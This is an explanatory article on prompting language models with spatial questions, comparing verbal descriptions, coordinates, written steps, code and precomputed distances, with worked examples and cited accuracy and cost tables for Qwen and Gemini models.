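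A model's answers to spatial questions depend on the accuracy of the numbers in its prompt. *Thinking with Spatial Code for Physical-World Video Reasoning* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a video of a room, lists each object's position, size and orientation, and passes the list to Qwen3-4B, a small text-only model. The paper calls this list "spatial code", though it is JSON-style data rather than a program. Qwen answered 56.5% of questions about the rooms correctly, and 60.0% after further training. When given the true positions instead of the estimated ones, the trained model scored 73.2%, compared with 79.2% for people. Errors in the estimated positions therefore lowered its score by about 13 points, while training had raised it by only 3.5.

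One of their examples shows what a question about viewpoint requires. Someone stands at a dishwasher at (−4.50, −0.96), facing a table at (−3.37, 1.64), and asks where the washer at (−4.93, 0.22) is. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from the video, answered front-right. From the coordinates, the solver can proceed as follows:

1. The direction from the dishwasher to the table is (1.13, 2.59), which is "forward". Turning it a quarter-turn counterclockwise gives "left", (−2.59, 1.13).
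2. The direction from the dishwasher to the washer is (−0.43, 1.18).
3. Multiplying matching parts of "forward" and the washer's direction and adding them gives about 2.57. This is positive, so the washer is in front.
4. Doing the same with "left" gives about 2.45, which is also positive, so the washer is front-left.

A short program could do this without error. The model would only have to work out that "facing the table" defines forward.

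### The nearest object, asked four ways

Question (c) asks whether the lamp at (1,2) or the sofa at (9,2) is nearer to the table at (4,6). From the coordinates, a solver needs:

- four subtractions, which give differences of 3 and 4 for the lamp and 5 and 4 for the sofa
- four squares, 9 and 16 for the lamp and 25 and 16 for the sofa
- two additions, 25 for the lamp and 41 for the sofa
- one comparison, which shows that the lamp is nearer

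That makes 11 operations. The solver doesn't need square roots, because the smaller distance also has the smaller square. If the prompt gives the distances, only the comparison remains.

Here are four ways to ask a spatial question. The first three prompts begin with the same description: "On this floor plan, x grows to the right and y grows upward. The lamp is at (1,2), the table at (4,6) and the sofa at (9,2)."

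**Coordinates, direct answer:** "Which is nearer the table, the lamp or the sofa? Answer with one word."

When the objects' positions are given as coordinates, the prompt can ask the model to write out the steps: "For the lamp and then the sofa, write the difference in x from the table, the difference in y, and the sum of their squares. Then say which object is nearer."

**Code:** "Write and run a program that finds which object is nearer the table, and report its output." A suitable program is:

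```
from math import dist
table = (4, 6)
objects = {"lamp": (1, 2), "sofa": (9, 2)}
print(min(objects, key=lambda name: dist(objects[name], table)))
```

Here the model only has to copy six numbers and choose the right function.

A prompt can state precomputed distances and ask for a verbal comparison, as in "The lamp is 5.0 units from the table and the sofa is 6.4 units from it. Which is nearer the table?"

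This scene is too easy to show differences between the prompts. Most current models would probably answer correctly with all four, and a direct answer has an even chance of being right by luck. The lamp and the sofa are also both four units below the table, so a model only needs to compare their horizontal distances from it, 3 and 5. Moving the sofa to (9,5) makes a better test. Its squared distance from the table becomes 25 + 1 = 26, against 25 for the lamp. A model that adds the horizontal and vertical differences gets 6 for the sofa and 7 for the lamp, so it wrongly chooses the sofa.

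Rounding precomputed numbers can also hide the answer. The moved sofa's distance is about 5.1, so rounding to whole numbers would give 5 for both objects.

The gap between the two prompts widens as the number of objects grows. Finding the nearest of n objects takes 6n − 1 operations if the prompt gives coordinates and n − 1 comparisons if it gives distances. With 20 objects, that is 119 operations or 19. If each operation independently had a 1% chance of error, a model would get all 119 right about 30% of the time and all 19 right about 83% of the time. Some errors wouldn't change the answer, such as a slightly wrong distance to a faraway object, but the gap would still be large.

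### What the alternatives cost

*From Symbolic to Geometric* (Chu, Azarijoo and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of similar options using Qwen3-8B on a harder question, the distance from a point to a road given as a long list of coordinates.

| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, direct answer | 1,079 | 40 | 1.2 |
| Coordinates, written steps | 1,079 | 3,954 | 139.6 |
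| Calling a distance tool | 1,438 | 997 | 22.1 |
| Native location input | 30 | 31 | 1.9 |

Answering with written steps took more than a hundred times as long as answering directly, but many of the direct answers were invalid.

The last row is Chu and colleagues' own proposal. A separate network turns the shape and position of each place into a vector (a list of numbers), and the language model receives that vector in place of a word. They trained Qwen3-8B to use these vectors, then asked it which of several roads was nearest to a point.

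| Model and input | Beijing (%) | Los Angeles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, place names | 22.7 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, coordinates | 71.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on coordinates as text | 20.3 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on native input | 80.5 | 83.6 |

The first two rows give another reason to include coordinates. Without them, Gemini has to recall where individual streets are, and it mostly can't. In the last two rows, the same small model learned far more from training on the native input than from the same kind of training on written coordinates.

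A model has to be trained to use native input, and its answers are still estimates, unlike a program's. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading coordinates, was still better at estimating the areas of buildings in Beijing and the lengths of roads in Los Angeles. Chu and colleagues left tool use out of their accuracy tests because they wanted to measure what models can do unaided. Their results therefore don't show that native input is more accurate than calling a distance function, and for an exact distance it almost certainly isn't.

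### Matching the format to the question

| Question | Format to try first | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing one stated relation, as in (a) | Words and a direct answer | Distances, and the position of anything the words leave out |
| Joining verbal relations with no known positions, as in (b) | Words and written steps | Speed, and reliability on long chains |
| Nearest object or exact distance, as in (c) | Coordinates and code | Little, if the positions are right |
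| The same question without code | Precomputed distances | Any question the distances don't cover |
| Left or right from someone's viewpoint | Coordinates, the direction they face, and code or written steps | Simplicity, since someone has to supply the facing direction |
| A route through a maze or building | Coordinates of cells and walls, and a search program | The chance to ask loosely |
| A judgement such as "runs alongside" | Precomputed numbers and a question in words | Independence from whoever chose the numbers |

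Asking in words is a good choice for the first two rows, and whenever the user has only a verbal description. Turning "the lamp is left of and below the table" into coordinates means making up distances, which the model will treat as facts. StepGame deliberately makes up distances too, with its rule that every relation is one grid step.

For the other rows, a description in words leaves out information needed to answer the question. A user who has coordinates should normally keep them in the prompt, even when adding distances or relations, because a later question may require them. With a small model and a long list of coordinates, though, the extra numbers may distract the model more than they help. Nobody seems to have measured that trade-off.

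How a question is put matters most for small models, those with up to about ten billion parameters. JSON coordinates helped them most in Martorell's grids, but those involved single digits and one comparison at a time. For anything that takes multiplication, it is safer to precompute the result. It is better still to precompute the relation itself ("the lamp is nearer the table than the sofa is"), since the small models in Han and colleagues' tests couldn't always interpret the raw numbers. The choice matters much less for large reasoning models, which can work out question (c) from coordinates in a few lines, though the main drawback is the time this takes.

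With a code tool, the model only has to plan the calculation, but it can still plan it wrongly. If DeepSeek-R1 had made its error with the starting points in a program, the program would still have calculated the wrong distance. It helps to read the program to see what it measures, for example whether "distance between the sofa and the table" means between their centers or their nearest edges. For large furniture in a small room, that choice can change the answer.

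If a program has already calculated the distances, it can usually compare them too, and then question (c) doesn't need a language model. A model becomes useful when the question depends on something that no formula states. For example, the lamp is 8 units from the sofa, or 4 meters if a unit is half a meter, and someone might ask whether that is close enough to read by. Code should do the subtraction, and the model can judge whether 4 meters is too far for a reading lamp.
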